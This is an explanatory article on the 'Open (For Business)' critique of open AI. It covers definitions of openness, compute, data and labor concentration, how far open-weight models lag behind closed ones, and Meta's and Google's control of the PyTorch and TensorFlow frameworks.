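# "Open (For Business)": Widder, West and Whittaker's critique of open AI and concentrated power

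## What does the critique claim?

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argued that 'open' AI does not by itself take power away from the largest technology companies, and that those companies often profit from it. 'Open' AI, which has no connection with the company OpenAI, is a loose name for artificial intelligence systems whose developers let outsiders inspect, reuse or build on at least one part of them. That part is often the model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its answers. A model whose weights people can download is an open-weight model. The paper disputed the view, held by many advocates, that such releases will spread power by making small firms and universities less dependent on the few technology companies that can afford to build capable models.

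David Gray Widder worked at Carnegie Mellon University at the time, Meredith Whittaker at the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Signal messaging app, and Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. They wrote "Open (For Business)" because, in the lobbying over AI regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, many of the companies that called most loudly for an exemption for open source AI were the same companies that open AI was supposed to challenge.

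### From the 2023 paper to the *Nature* version

Widder and colleagues posted the paper on SSRN, a repository for research papers, on 18 August 2023. Widder, Whittaker and West published a revised version, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, in *Nature* on 28 November 2024 (volume 635, pages 827–833). They dropped "Big Tech" from the title and instead called the systems closed.

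The 2023 and 2024 abstracts differ in content as well as length. In 2023, Widder, West and Whittaker began by saying that developers used 'open' and 'open source' in confusing ways, as "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". They then announced a history of open source software and a case study of OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit promising to share its work and had since closed most of it off. In 2024 they dropped OpenAI from the abstract, raised the industry's concentration in the second sentence, and listed the five things they would examine: models, data, labor, software frameworks and computing power.

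The critique's wording changed between 2023 and 2024 in two ways that matter for its argument. In 2023, Widder, West and Whittaker wrote that even the fullest openness cannot by itself guarantee "meaningful competition in AI" or give everyone democratic access to it. In 2024 they wrote that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". The later claim is stronger, because a release that helped smaller competitors a good deal without ensuring competition would be consistent with the first claim but not the second. The charge against the companies also changed. In the 2023 abstract, they described how companies invest in open projects, set the standards by which others develop AI and benefit from contributors' unpaid work. In the 2024 abstract, they attributed the harm to rhetoric about openness, which companies wield "in ways that exacerbate rather than reduce concentration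 of power", and compared this to the co-opting of older software projects.

### Why a definition written for software fits AI badly

"Open source" comes from software. In an interview in the AI Now Institute's *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI*, West summed up the principles of 1990s open source: transparent and documented software, source code anyone could tinker with, and a license that allowed wide use without payment. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, keeps the formal definition.

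That definition works because people write source code, other people can read it, and a computer can rebuild the working program from it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with a language model. A model's behavior emerges when training code processes a very large body of data, rather than being written line by line. Even the developers struggle to repeat the process and get the same result.

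An AI system has several parts that can be released separately, whereas a program had one that mattered most. A developer can publish the weights and withhold the training data, or publish the code and withhold the weights. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) pointed out that code and weights without the documentation and training data do not give people the freedoms that open source is supposed to give. Widder and colleagues also noted that, even with full disclosure, people cannot tell exactly how a model will perform in a given setting by reading its code and documentation.

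Widder, West and Whittaker chose a very broad definition of 'open' AI. They count a system as open if its developer offers one or more components for inspection, reuse or extension, and they knowingly include claims of openness they regard as "borderline dishonest". They did not mean to endorse openwashing, which is calling a system open when the access does not justify the word. They wanted to study how the word works in policy debates, where justified and unjustified uses both have influence. With a definition this broad, their argument has to hold for the most open systems too, because showing that a barely open system leaves power where it was proves little about openness.

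They sorted what openness can offer into three attributes:

- **Transparency** is the ability to get at a system's source code, documentation and data and check them.
- **Reusability** is the practical ability, together with the legal permission, for others to use the code or data again.
- **Extensibility** is the ability to build on a finished model, chiefly by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting a trained model for a particular use at far lower cost than training one from scratch.

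Each of these comes in degrees. For the degrees the authors relied on Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Irene Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distinguished six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can reach any part of the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps. OpenAI put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
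3. Hosted: people use the model through an interface on the developer's own servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud or API access: outside programs can send the model queries, and sometimes fine-tune it, without anyone receiving a copy.
5. Downloadable: people can take the model away, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every component is available, with at least basic documentation.

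Solaiman also observed that, among language models announced between 2018 and 2022, those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be more closed. A single scale from closed to open hides some differences, since the developers of two downloadable systems can withhold quite different things. The European Open Source AI Index therefore treats openness as "composite" as well as gradual, and scores models on each part separately.

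### LLaMA-2 against GPT-Neo

Widder and colleagues made the same point with LLaMA-2 and GPT-Neo, two language models that people had called open. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and described it as open source. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built GPT-Neo.

| Component | LLaMA-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download | Free to download |
| Training data | Little disclosed | Public: the Pile, a collection of 22 smaller datasets that EleutherAI compiled |
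| Code | Little open beyond the weights | Training code available |
| Documentation | No "meaningful transparency", least of all on data | Detailed information on training and configuration |
| License | Meta's own, without the Open Source Initiative's recognition | MIT license, a long-established open source license |

Widder, West and Whittaker don't judge LLaMA-2's code separately, so that entry follows the European Open Source AI Index, which finds very little of Meta's Llama models open except the weights, "the most inscrutable component". The other entries are the three authors' own assessments.

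LLaMA-2 is highly extensible, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, and fairly reusable, since Meta's license permits commercial use, but it offers little transparency. GPT-Neo offers all three. Solaiman classed GPT-Neo as fully open. Her survey predates LLaMA-2, but by her criterion LLaMA-2 would be classed as downloadable.

Transparency makes possible some research that weights alone would not allow. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James described one example, a study of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers injected new information into Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorized or forgot it. They needed the full training dataset and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, both of which Ai2 had published.

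### Has a definition settled the matter?

In 2023, "Open (For Business)" noted that there was no agreed definition of open source AI. The Open Source Initiative was working on one, and published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, a month before the *Nature* article. To meet this definition, a developer must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters (including the weights), the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

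The Open Source AI Definition does not require developers to release data that they cannot legally share. The Open Source Initiative wanted open source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where privacy law restricts sharing patient records. Paris and colleagues report that many critics attacked this concession. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended it in the Initiative's *Release of the Industry’s First Open Source AI Definition* (2024), arguing that a purer standard that no model builder would meet could backfire. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) found the definition valuable mainly for what it ruled out.

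Volunteers who tried the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI on existing models passed EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project. They failed Meta's LLaMA-2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's X. Meta rejected the definition at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). The results support the contrast that Widder and colleagues drew, though the Initiative stressed that they were not a certification. T5's pass also shows a limit of the definition. It measures access to a system, and a company such as Google, whose power is at issue, can grant full access without giving up its position.

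Two years later, few prominent developers meet even the standard that critics thought too lenient. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the newer definition requires. Its chart mixes two standards, because it prints this count beside the ten points of the older software definition, which don't require such an account. Some systems go further. A Swiss public consortium, praised in Mozilla's foreword, released weights, data and training code, and Olmo is another example.

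Licensing has become more open since 2023, while data has changed less. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had licenses the Initiative approves, but that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. Widder, West and Whittaker's complaint about LLaMA-2's license therefore applies less to today's leading open-weight models than to those of 2023, but their complaint about its data still applies to most of them. The definition may change again. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on its future.

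### The argument and its two conclusions

Definitions are the groundwork. The claims about power rest on a longer chain of reasoning, which Widder and colleagues spread over the whole paper. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system has several components, and a developer can release some and keep others.
2. A developer who releases all of them lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a finished system.
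3. Power over AI lies mainly with those who can build large systems from scratch, because they make the decisions that shape a model, and who can run such systems for the public at scale.
4. Building and running them takes compute (processing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers), carefully prepared data and a great deal of human labor, and only a few companies can command all of these.
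5. Releasing a system does not hand those resources to anyone else.
6. **The insufficiency claim:** openness alone therefore does not spread power over AI.
7. Companies that release models and development frameworks, the libraries of ready-made code with which others build AI, get to set standards and collect improvements from outside developers for free.
8. The same companies invoke openness when they lobby for lighter regulation.
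9. What they gain in these ways outweighs what their releases give to competitors.
10. **The entrenchment claim:** large companies therefore use openness, and talk of it, to increase their power.

The insufficiency claim needs no evidence about anyone's motives or profits. It holds if power depends on even one scarce resource that openness leaves in the same few hands. A critic would have to attack the third or fourth step, for instance by showing that people can do most of what matters with downloaded models on modest hardware.

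The entrenchment claim requires much more evidence. Its defenders have to show that companies gained from particular releases, and that this left them stronger relative to everyone else than if they had kept the systems closed. Widder, West and Whittaker support the first part with episodes from the history of open source software and statements by executives. They leave the comparison with competitors largely implicit, and it is the hardest part to prove because a company can profit from a release that helps its rivals even more. Their wording varies accordingly. In the body of the 2023 paper, they write that unless someone checks the power of large companies, 'open' AI "could serve to further concentrate" it, which is much easier to defend than the "frequently" of the 2024 abstract.

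Widder, West and Whittaker also limited their claims. They called maximally open AI a "necessary" but not a "sufficient" condition of a level playing field, so the paper is not a case for closed models. They took no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, and they credited the most open systems with making some kinds of research and accountability possible. In a footnote, they said that more than one of them doubts that AI can ever be democratized. They were less neutral in the closing pages, where they warned that pinning hopes on open source AI in isolation "could make things far worse". That warning draws on their entrenchment claim, since openness that merely fell short would leave things as they were.

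## Can open models spread power while compute, data and labor stay concentrated?

The claim that openness alone won't spread power depends on only a few companies being able to obtain the compute, data and labor that large AI systems need. Widder and colleagues argued this in 2023 for each resource separately. Some of their figures were poor, and both the price of AI and the list of companies making open-weight models have changed a lot since.

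### Compute

Training a large model takes enormous processing power, and so does inference, or running the finished model to produce answers. Widder and colleagues argued that inference can cost far more than training because a popular product answers questions all day. They quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told Congress that the company was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better".

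The general point about inference may well be right, but the main figure "Open (For Business)" gives for it is weak. The paper cites what it calls an "armchair estimate" that running ChatGPT took more compute each week than training GPT-4 had. The estimate came from *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption*, an article in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, which compared ChatGPT's weekly running costs with its own training costs, not GPT-4's. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Peeling The Onion’s Layers*, put the running cost at about $700,000 a day, or $4.9 million a week, and dated the estimate to early February 2023. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March, so ChatGPT was still running on an earlier model.

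Spending by the leading AI companies has since grown enormously. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, and downloading another company's model weights doesn't give a company the money to build one.

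Most developers of open models in 2023 rented their compute. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon model on Amazon's cloud, and Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion there too. EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind GPT-Neo, got access to Amazon's machines through its sponsors. A successful open model could therefore bring more business to one of the companies that open models were supposed to challenge.

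Nvidia's software creates a further dependency. CUDA, the proprietary system programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, supports only those chips. OpenAI released Triton as an open source alternative, but in 2023 Triton also worked only on Nvidia hardware. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that CUDA was never really the source of Nvidia's advantage. He says that the Chinese company DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit one generation of Nvidia chips, and that the model runs poorly on Google's chips. If he's right, open software would remove less of the dependency than the 2023 paper implied, because developers can tailor a model's weights to one company's hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that two lines of Nvidia chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing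 power in late 2025.

### Data

Data should be the easiest of the three resources to share, since anyone can copy a file. In 2023, many open models drew on the Pile or Common Crawl, a nonprofit's regularly updated archive of web pages. Widder and colleagues argued that neither is ready to use. Developers still have to filter out junk, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to include.

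Their best example was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model built by BigScience, an international research collaboration. The team combined 498 datasets with text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages (*BLOOM*, 2022). *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes how the team assembled them during a year-long project, setting rules for governing the data as well as cleaning it.

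But once a team publishes a cleaned corpus, others needn't repeat the work of curation. *Dolma* (2024) offers anyone three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training, more than Meta used for LLaMA-2. Widder, West and Whittaker said that no open model compared with Google's closed PaLM-2, reportedly trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, and gave LLaMA-2's training data as around 1 trillion. But Meta's own paper, *Llama 2* (2023), gives 2 trillion, more than half of PaLM-2's reported total, so the gap was smaller than they suggested. The lower figure fits Meta's previous model, which had 1 to 1.4 trillion according to *LLaMA* (2023).

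Meta also became more secretive about its training data, listing the sources for the first LLaMA but not for LLaMA-2. The list for the first model included the proportion from each source, such as 67 percent from Common Crawl. Meta's researchers described one book collection as being in the public domain and another, Books3, only as "publicly available", which does not mean that the writers had agreed to its use.

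Developers often train on text, images and code without asking the people who made them, and defend this as fair use under copyright law. Widder, West and Whittaker thought that defense was legally questionable, but they still didn't want closed datasets, because secrecy makes it hard for people to check whether a developer has used their work.

Some communities object to opening their data. Paul Azunre, founder of the open source project Ghana NLP, warned that an open source movement "championed by the richest global tech companies" could become a means of exploiting African researchers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, argued that indigenous people often lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so giving away their data would let others colonize them digitally. It wrote a license based on guardianship instead. This argument ties data to compute, because if only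 rich companies can afford to train on a dataset, they gain most from its release. Mozilla's 2026 report on open source AI nevertheless opens with a New Zealand broadcaster, evidently Te Hiku, whose license restricts access to its data so that the communities that gave the recordings keep control of them.

### Labor

People label training data, rate a model's answers so that developers can adjust it, and moderate what it produces. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya for some of this work through Sama, an outsourcing firm. The workers repeatedly had to read and view disturbing material, for low wages and without meaningful support. They later unionized and asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate. For its Bard chatbot, Google relied on workers from Accenture and Appen, who reportedly had little training and very tight deadlines.

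Widder and colleagues noticed that companies disclose almost nothing about data labeling work and that critics rarely count this omission as a lack of openness. Most of what the paper could report about the work came from journalists and from workers' own organizing. This is a good criticism of how people judge openness, since a developer can publish its weights, code and data and still hide who did the labeling and under what conditions.

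Labor is less convincing as a barrier to competitors. Widder, West and Whittaker say that it costs a significant amount, but give no total. They cite reporting that OpenAI's Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour. At that rate, wages for ten thousand hours would come to less than $20,000, which is trivial beside the cost of compute. The low pay that makes this work exploitative also makes it affordable to smaller developers. Experienced engineers are much more expensive, but the paper lists engineering and hardly discusses it.

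Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. The developer of a downloadable model often doesn't see how people use it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In 2023, open models clearly trailed closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averaged four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of the period counted as 100, and gave the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

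*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. By 3 December 2026 it had grown to 93 days, because Moonshot's model had not changed since early November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

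Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Open models take longer to catch up on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on a discussion forum, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure deserves some weight. Companies also hold back their strongest models for a while, and none of these methods can measure that delay.

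A lag of a few months behind closed models can be long commercially, even if it is short for anyone who wants to use AI. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that open models are perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Prices have fallen too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The rate depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Mozilla's figure for models as good as GPT-4 is a 60-fold fall in 45 months, or about threefold a year.

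Even the slower rates weaken the 2023 argument about inference, because an organization that needs a fixed quality of answers can buy them for much less each year. But this doesn't favor open models in particular. The economist Alex Tabarrok, commenting on the same Epoch AI research, points out that closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, so open models are less of a threat to closed ones than they appear (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

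### Has power spread, or moved to other large firms?

More organizations can now train a strong model than in 2023. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, covered early 2026 releases including a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI, an American start-up he hadn't heard of before, and a 105-billion-parameter model from Sarvam in India. Moonshot and DeepSeek are much newer and smaller than Google or Microsoft. But Alibaba and Amazon both run large cloud businesses, and Amazon's cloud hosted most of the open models that Widder, West and Whittaker listed. Releasing Ergo gives Amazon, one of the companies they were worried about, a further role in AI.

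*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest data on whose open models people choose. It analyzes 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day. Many of its comparisons also leave out models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading some old models that nobody really uses. It measures concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many small sellers.

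They found that power over this market had dispersed, then begun to concentrate again in 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. Over the most recent year, Chinese models overtook American ones, with 17.1 percent of downloads compared with 15.8 percent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14 percent. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to about 39 percent.

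These numbers reflect use more than the ability to build models. The most downloaded developer of the last year, with 16.4 percent of downloads, was a community that repackages other developers' models. Longpre and colleagues still found the dispersal when they credited downloads to the maker of the original model. However, half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, thousands of times smaller than Moonshot's largest. Download counts also leave out most hosted use, where one copy can serve millions of people. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, which gave them unusually good data and a stake in the subject.

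Hosted use has moved toward open-weight models as well. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of traffic through one routing service, run by Vercel, rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. Customers who can switch this easily have some power over their suppliers, which counts against the stronger 2024 wording that openness alone "does not perturb" concentration. It is compatible with the narrower point that openness doesn't supply the means to train a leading model, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba still had to find their own chips, engineers and money.

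Some of them may also have depended on closed models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the cost of collecting human examples and ratings. In 2026 three American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted against distillation by Chinese companies. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming 佘宗明, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 improved through original changes to its architecture. The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro got better even after American companies strengthened their defenses.

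That is weak evidence against the view that Chinese progress is all copying. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so whatever went into K3 carried over. The defenses may also have let some copying through. If distillation explains part of the catching up, open-weight developers depend on closed companies to go first and could fall further behind if those companies blocked them. Distillation would also make it hard for a closed company to keep its advantage for long.

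### Publicly funded models

Public funding can let developers train a model without renting computing power from a technology company. BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and Widder, West and Whittaker called this the "scant exception that proves the rule". There have been more exceptions since. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) presents a French model with open data and describes European efforts to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. The Swiss consortium that released its national model in full also trained it on public supercomputers.

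Such projects let a public body control the decisions that shape a model, which it can't do by fine-tuning someone else's. They still depend on some private companies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Jean Zay, BigScience trained BLOOM on its Nvidia chips, and the finished model ran on Amazon's cloud. No public project appears among the flagship releases that Raschka compares with the leading closed models. Public compute programs would have to pay for far larger machines to produce one that does.

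### What fits on an ordinary computer

Whether someone needs a cloud to reuse a model depends first on memory. A computer has to hold all of the model's parameters in memory while running the model, and their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter, but people can round the parameters to 4 bits each, called quantization, usually with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 7 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes = 3.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, while a trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB.

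| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Median download in 2025 | 406 million | 0.2 GB |
| Lucie-7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 88 GB |
| Arcee AI's Trinity Large | 400 billion | 200 GB |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

These figures leave out the extra memory a model needs for the text it is working on. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token (55 billion in Ergo's case). This reduces the amount of computation, but the computer normally still has to keep the rest in memory.

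Widder and colleagues wrote that deploying a large model for public use almost always means leasing cloud infrastructure from one of a few big technology companies. They made an exception for "individual tinkering", and mentioned Stanford's Alpaca, a model that people could run on a laptop. That exception has become important because the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A doctor's office or a small firm can therefore run a capable model on its own computer, keep its data private and pay no cloud company. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied an online community of people who run models locally and found that they do so partly for privacy and local control.

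The claim in "Open (For Business)" holds up better for the largest models and for services with many users. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on a common index, and the best on a single data-center chip scored 23 points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named infrastructure and compute costs as a difficulty with open models, the most common answer, and 17 percent named performance. Customers who don't want to buy servers can choose among many hosting companies, so they needn't deal with Amazon, Google or Microsoft directly. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak 2026) points out that several apparently competing services may rely on the same cloud or chip supplier.

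## What do large companies gain from open frameworks and open models?

One piece of evidence that large companies profit from openness comes from development frameworks, the code libraries used to build models. These are almost always open source, and the two dominant ones in 2023 were Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow.

### How a company profits from a framework

A company writes a framework for its own use and gives it away. Researchers, students and engineers elsewhere learn it because it saves them work, and it becomes standard. The models they build with it fit the company's own systems, "Lego-like", as Widder and colleagues put it. The company can put a good outside idea into its products cheaply, often without paying for the research. If it also sells computing power, it can make the framework run especially well on its own machines to attract customers.

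Meta wrote PyTorch for internal use and released it publicly in 2017. By 2022 most academic AI papers used it. Meta was still funding it in 2023, when three of PyTorch's four lead contributors were Meta employees and the fourth was a former employee. On an earnings call that year, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said PyTorch had become the industry standard and that this was "very valuable for us" because it made outside developers' work easier to integrate with Meta's technology.

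Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and still directs and funds it. Google designed it to work smoothly with its TPUs, the AI chips central to its cloud business. A developer who learns TensorFlow therefore has a reason to rent Google's machines.

Zuckerberg's remark is good evidence that Meta benefits, but we can't tell from it whether Meta gained more than its rivals. They get the same free tool and the same outside improvements, and OpenAI built its GPT models with PyTorch too.

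### Four precedents

Widder and colleagues place PyTorch in a longer history. In 1998, Microsoft executives described open source in internal memos as a threat to the company's revenue. Other companies found ways to use it:

- **IBM and Linux.** In 1999 IBM invested $1 billion in Linux, largely to weaken Microsoft.
- **Google and Android.** Google bought Android in 2005 and released it as open source in 2007. Outside developers wrote apps for it, and the apps attracted phone buyers.
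- **Amazon and MongoDB.** In 2019 Amazon made its own version of MongoDB, a popular open source database, and sold it as a cloud service. MongoDB's head had complained that cloud companies took all the value of open source and gave nothing back.
- **Meta and PyTorch.** Meta gave away a framework and can now absorb what others make with it.

These cases support the entrenchment claim to very different degrees. IBM used Linux against a company that dominated its market, which probably made that market more competitive. Amazon didn't release anything. The 2023 paper describes Amazon as "forking" MongoDB (copying the code and developing it separately) in the main text, but as re-implementing the database in a summary box. If Amazon wrote its own code, it took MongoDB's design and customers more than the work of MongoDB's volunteers.

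Android is the strongest precedent. In 2022, Britain's competition regulator found that Google and Apple effectively had a duopoly in mobile systems. Android's open license had encouraged competition between apps, but it hadn't made it easier to launch a rival operating system. The European Commission also fined Google 4.3 billion euros (the paper says dollars), largely for contracts that made phone makers install its search app and browser if they wanted its app store. Android's open code attracted phone makers, whom Google then controlled through its closed apps.

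### Did Meta control anyone through PyTorch?

A company benefits from releasing a framework or model openly when doing so saves it money or brings in business. It gains control only if it can make others accept decisions they would rather refuse. PyTorch's license limits Meta's control because anyone who dislikes Meta's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately, though this is harder for some companies than for others.

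In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) studied what happened after Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that runs open source projects, in September 2022. Anyone could use the code freely before and after the transfer, so the main change was who could decide its future. Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and compared company employees with people who had no known company affiliation. They also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which remained under Google, to allow for the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT.

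| Group | Chance of contributing in a given month, before | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| All outside companies | 11% | 15% |
| Chip makers | 10% | 20% |
| Other outside companies | 12% | 11% |

These percentages follow from Yue and Nagle's reported coefficients. The researchers describe the chip makers' increase as 47 percent because they divide by the later level, but participation doubled from its starting level. For outside companies as a whole, the increase after the handover was not statistically significant. Meta's participation rose in the months before the announcement and then dropped sharply, so total activity hardly changed.

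Chip makers had the most to fear from Meta. A company such as Intel has to write code that connects PyTorch to its chips, and Meta could have dropped support for those chips after Intel had done the work. App developers need only PyTorch's general commands, which Meta had little reason to change. Nvidia was the one chip maker that didn't contribute more, probably because PyTorch depended heavily on Nvidia's chips.

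This is fairly good evidence that Meta had some power over chip makers despite the open license. But the study covers only one project, and the handover affected every PyTorch contributor, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The Linux Foundation also helps fund Nagle's research.

But Meta gave much of that power away. Its leaders had said they invested in PyTorch partly to control the technology's future, yet by 2022 they evidently preferred outside help. Zuckerberg described PyTorch's value to Meta after the handover, so the company did not need sole formal control to keep those benefits.

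### Who runs PyTorch now?

The PyTorch handover mostly spread power among other large companies. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the first board members. According to Osborne's *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the board handles business matters such as funding, while the project kept its existing technical leadership. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could give code changes final approval, because the public code was a copy of Meta's internal version.

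The foundation has since widened its membership, adding 16 members in 2025, and the chair of its technical advisory council works at Lightning AI, a much smaller company (PyTorch Foundation (2026)). By July 2026 it hosted six projects, including vLLM, a widely used program for running models, according to AI Engineer's *What does it take to build a personal, local, private AI Agent*.

The project also has a lead core maintainer, who decides when the other core maintainers can't agree. In April 2026, PyTorch still listed the lead as Soumith Chintala, who created PyTorch while working at Facebook (now Meta). By June, PyTorch (2026) listed Alban Desmaison instead.

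*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta wrote 84 percent of PyTorch's code changes before it handed the project over, and that Google wrote 85 percent of TensorFlow's. PyTorch's second-largest contributor was Quansight, a consultancy that Meta paid. So the charge that companies rely on "free labor" doesn't fit the frameworks very well, though it better fits the models and research that people produce with them.

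Osborne and colleagues also interviewed ten developers from outside companies. One described regular private meetings between his employer and PyTorch's maintainers, which gave some companies advance notice of plans for the publicly available code. He also said that outsiders struggled to join some discussions because the proposals referred to confidential plans.

### TensorFlow lost anyway

Google followed much the same strategy with TensorFlow as Meta did with PyTorch, and started two years earlier. But by the time of Yue and Nagle's study, almost 70 percent of machine learning papers with published code used PyTorch. They attribute this to PyTorch's ease of use and the many tools around it. Google's tight control may also have hurt TensorFlow. Developers told Osborne and colleagues that Google planned TensorFlow's development internally and that they couldn't see where the project was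 going. Outside companies were already contributing less to TensorFlow before Meta gave up control of PyTorch.

Google has since turned to JAX, a newer framework of its own, which it used to train its Gemini models. It had released TensorFlow partly to bring developers to its chips, called TPUs, but developers preferred PyTorch, a rival's framework. Google has therefore worked to make PyTorch run on TPUs. Its employees made 1,614 changes to PyTorch's code during the period that Yue and Nagle studied, almost all of them for this purpose.

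TensorFlow's decline is a problem for any simple version of the claim that open frameworks entrench the companies that release them. Google released the framework, directed it and tied it to its own hardware, but still failed to keep developers. The decline is weaker support for the hope that openness would spread power, since developers moved to PyTorch, which was created by Meta, another very large company.

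### The LLaMA leak and free labor

In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. Within a week, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and developers began to adapt the model. A Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that Meta was the "one clear winner", because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Most outside improvements built on Meta's design, so Meta could add them directly to its products. Widder and colleagues thought this explained why Meta later let businesses use LLaMA-2.

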